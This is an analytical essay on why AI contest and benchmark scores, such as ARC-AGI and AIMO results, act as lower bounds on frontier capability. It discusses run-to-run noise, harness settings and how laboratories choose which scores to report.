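Let *P* be the best score that any laboratory could obtain on a test. A laboratory can run every published entry as well as the systems it has built itself, so *P* ≥ *C*, the contest-legal score. Also, *P* ≥ *F*, the score that the frontier system got when somebody tested it. *C* can be higher or lower than *F*.

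A prize result can be far below frontier capability. When the 2025 contest closed, NVARC was six points ahead of the best laboratory model. Three months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think was 60 points ahead of NVARC. The winning score was still 24.03%, so nobody could have used it to detect the change.

### Copying an entry and adding to it

The argument's first step doesn't hold for MindsAI's 55.5% score in the 2024 ARC Prize, because the team kept its method private and nobody could copy it. For that contest, the argument supports only the ARChitects' 53.5%. Live leaderboards have the same problem, since a team can hold first place for months before it publishes anything.

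Extra compute does not always help, because in a vote more attempts can make a popular wrong answer more likely to win. But a laboratory that noticed this on practice problems could go back to its original settings, so the extra chips would do it no harm. Adding another model works similarly. Suppose a laboratory's model solves 18% of a set of ARC puzzles and the contest winner solves 24%. An entry may make two guesses per grid, so the laboratory could take one from each system. The pair would solve about 24% if the winner solves every puzzle the laboratory's model does, and about 42% if they solve entirely different ones. The real figures would be slightly lower because each system gives up its second guess.

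The word "could" matters in the third step because laboratories sell general models and have little reason to build puzzle specialists, so their released models sometimes score below the winner. In a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet put GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of that year, at 5% on ARC-AGI-1, when the ARChitects had scored 53.5%. This gap is consistent with the argument because it means OpenAI had not yet got from its models the performance a small team had got from a smaller one.

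A prize result also sets a lower bound only on performance on that test. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 played ARC-AGI-3 games through a hand-made harness. It scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A laboratory that copied a specialised entry would match its score but might not gain the general ability that Chollet wants to measure.

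Outsiders cannot see some systems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its newest public model, over safety concerns. ARC Prize tests some models before release, and its policy allows it to publish the results up to 30 days afterward, so a laboratory may know a model's ARC score well before the public does.

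### Two sets of problems are not one test

NVARC's system scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. When Nguyen and Trinh ran the team's released model on the semi-private tasks, it averaged 28.96%. Some of the five-point difference may be luck, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty, in which case a score on one is only a rough floor for the other.

When ARC Prize checks an outside submission, it allows for some difference between the system's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. It accepts a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, three on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. When two systems' scores come from different task sets, a lead smaller than these margins is weak evidence that one system is better.

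Each AIMO round uses entirely new problems. The top score of about 46 in AIMO 3 is a lower bound on how well frontier models can do on that round's problems. It probably implies an even higher lower bound for the easier problems of AIMO 2, but it doesn't provide a numerical bound for AIMO 4.

### The best of many noisy runs

A winning score is the highest of many scores, and this inflates it. If *n* runs of the same system have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best run is

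μ + σ × *e*(*n*)

where *e*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 200 draws, *e*(*n*) is about 2.75, so the expected best of 200 runs of Nitarach's unmodified system is 39.3 + 1.7 × 2.75, or about 44.

The table extends this to other numbers of runs. Its last column averages two runs for each entry, as the AIMO 3 organisers did for the final ranking, which cuts the standard deviation to 1.2. The bottom row is close to the size of the real field, as AIMO 3 had more than 4,000 teams according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement by Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

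| Entries of the same system | Expected best, one run each | Expected best, average of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| 21 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| 42 | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| 200 | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| 4,000 | 45.5 | 43.7 |

A laboratory that downloaded and reran the luckiest of 200 such notebooks should expect a score of about 39, not 44. The winning score therefore overstates the lower bound on typical performance by nearly five problems.

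Treating the field as 4,000 copies of one notebook is a simplification, because many teams had weaker systems and some had better ones. A normal curve also exaggerates the chance of extreme scores on a test that stops at 50. Even so, the top score of 46 that Nitarach reports is only half a problem above what luck could produce from 4,000 single runs. If 46 was instead a two-run average, luck would have taken Nitarach's system only to about 44, and the winner must have had a better system.

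Nitarach compares each submission to a lottery ticket. Any one run of the baseline had about a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more, so Nitarach recommends resubmitting the same system instead of adjusting it. Using all 42 permitted submissions this way would have given a 91% chance of at least one such score. Some of the variation has nothing to do with mathematics. Nitarach cites an Anthropic finding that competition for shared hardware alone can move a benchmark score by about six percentage points, or three problems out of 50.

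### Why risky entries won AIMO 3

An AIMO entry can also be built to gamble. Nakago's July 2026 talk traces this to the random order of the problems, because the notebook has to decide how long to spend on each without seeing what comes next. Nakago describes what a lucky run looks like:

- On an easy problem, the notebook accepts an answer after a few attempts and saves the time.
- On a medium problem, it keeps going until a clear majority forms.
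- On a hard problem, it stops early and hopes that one of the first few attempts was right, because waiting for a majority would probably cost a lot of time and might still produce the wrong answer.

An aggressive schedule of this kind scores lower on average than a cautious one, but its scores vary more. Nakago argues that a contest with a few prizes and many entrants rewards the upper confidence bound, which is the average plus some multiple of the spread.

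In the talk's illustration, about four of 200 risky entries reach 45. The following figures are invented to fit that result. Suppose a risky entry averages 38 with a standard deviation of 3.4, and a steady one averages 41 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The risky entry reaches 45 about once in 50 runs and the steady entry about once in 2,300, although the steady entry solves three more problems on average. With 200 risky entries in the field, at least one will almost certainly finish above the steady one.

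The winning entry may then be worse than one that lost. In this example, a laboratory that wanted the best public system should copy the steady entry, and the lower bound is 41, not the winner's 45 or its average of 38. Outsiders would need repeated runs of the leading entries to find that bound, and contests rarely publish those.

Nakago suggested accepting several answers to a problem and showing every problem at the start, so that entries no longer depend on their order. Either change would make the winning score a better measure of the winning system. The talk's slides list drawbacks, including rules that are harder to understand and new ways for contestants to extract information from the leaderboard.

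### Laboratory scores are lower bounds too

A model's measured score depends on how it is run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers had found that score hard to believe because the model could finish ordinary video games, so they read through its attempts.

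They found two causes in the harness. First, it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model also lost its early observations.

OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the deletions with compaction, which means summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model's limit is therefore far above 7.8%, and 38.3% is not its limit either.

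The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets Sol's improved score of 38.3% beside the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores do not show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5, because Sol's comes from the public games and ARC Prize measured Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If its improved score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 22%, below Opus 5's.

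Opus 5 could probably also do more than its 30.2% score showed. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the open-source AI agent toolkit Strands Agents, claims that Opus 5 reached that score in the company's own harness and completed every level. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Opus 5 also completed every level in a harness built by NVIDIA. Outside companies can normally run only the public games, so these results probably have the weakness that the Duke experiment exposed, and ARC Prize has not confirmed them. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with 30.2% being the most Opus 5 could do.

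The same thing happens in research mathematics, where the ProofCouncil tools solved two more of First Proof's problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, at about 50 times the cost.

### Which of Astra's scores counts

ARC Prize's two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra come from two setups: the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which adds OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. The table gives ARC Prize's scores and the cost of each full run, to the nearest $100, at several settings for how much the model reasons.

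| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More thinking helped a lot in the standard harness and made almost no difference in the adapter. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning switched off. The likely reason is that much of the thinking in the standard harness went into recovering what the model had already worked out.

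ARC Prize originally tested every model in the same plain harness, to measure the model rather than the engineering around it and to make models easier to compare. OpenAI argues that this handicaps models trained to work with their reasoning retained, and that a test should use the settings customers get. Replying to OpenAI's July results, Chollet ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

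Critics object that the adapter belongs to one company. Live Science describes it as closed to rival developers, while The Next Web notes that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both are partly right, since anyone can use the adapter with Astra, but Google and Anthropic cannot use it with their own models. The Next Web also criticises the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which used different harnesses, and admits to having published it. With the same harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

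The standard scores are better for measuring progress from one model to the next. The higher score is the right one to use as a floor under what a frontier system can do on the test, because ARC Prize ran the evaluation itself on hidden games and the adapter was not made for them. The higher score is also fairer to compare with a contest entry, because teams in the ARC-AGI-3 contest build their own harnesses, as Tufa Labs did for The Duck, and a laboratory model restricted to the standard harness would be at a disadvantage.

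Laboratories can also inflate their scores by running several versions of a test and reporting the best. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's embargoed draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live announcement gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at the max setting, and the later one is close to its result at the high setting, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. OpenAI told Fortune that such adjustments are normal. The difference hardly matters near the top of the scale, but the choice of setting can matter more elsewhere. The Next Web reports that OpenAI raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5% to 11.5% by using a reasoning level that it does not sell. The higher score misleads customers about the product, but it is a better measure of what the laboratory has.

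### Unclaimed prizes and low scores read as limits

A prize that nobody wins does not show that AI cannot do the task. The table compares five results with what frontier systems scored at the time or soon afterwards.

| Result that looked like a limit | What frontier systems scored |
|---|---|
| AIMO 2, spring 2025: best entry 34, nobody wins the prize for 47 out of 50 | o3-preview, 47 on the public-leaderboard problems in March 2025 |
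| K Prize, July 2025: winner at 7.5% | Nobody published a frontier run on the same issues |
| ARC-AGI-2, November 2025: best entry 24.03%, nobody wins the prize for 85% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% in February 2026; Claude Opus 5, 90.4% in July |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026: every frontier model under 1% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% in September |
| AIMO 3, 2026: nobody wins the prize for 47 out of 50 | Perfect scores at the IMO in July, on proofs |

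In AIMO 2, a laboratory already had a system, o3-preview, that scored 47 on one of the two problem sets, while the prize for scoring 47 on both went unclaimed. Nobody tested o3-preview on the other set, but the unclaimed prize clearly reflected the limits of entries running on four L4 chips.

When scores in AIMO 3 plateaued, most of the missing points were lost in choosing among answers in the time allowed. In the organisers' 100-attempt runs, gpt-oss-120b solved all but one problem at least once. That does not support a suggestion Deleted User 968128 made in December 2025, when the leading score was 38, that the organisers might have made the last five or ten problems very hard.

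After the 2025 ARC contest, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-2 "remains undefeated" and that people were still learning from it about the gap between artificial and human intelligence. The statement was accurate, since no system had reached 85%, but it was a useful guide to that gap for only a few months.

The low ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the laboratories' own models, so contest rules did not affect them. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives the best launch score as 0.50%, for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's launch article reported the benchmark makers' view that such scores showed how far AI remained from human adaptability. That may have been true of the March 2026 models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two slightly later models, and this kind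 of analysis led OpenAI to look at its own model's attempts and blame the harness. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the March models with their reasoning retained, so it is unclear how much of their failure was due to the models rather than the harness.

In July, Alberto took Sol's 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one in ten games that people beat with reasonable ease, and put human scores above 90%. But the score measures efficiency, so a system that finished every level with 3.6 times as many moves as the human baseline would also score about 7.8%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48%, well short of that baseline. Alberto was closer on the trend, remarking in the same article that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the line on the chart were simply extended. Astra scored 99.9% less than two months later.
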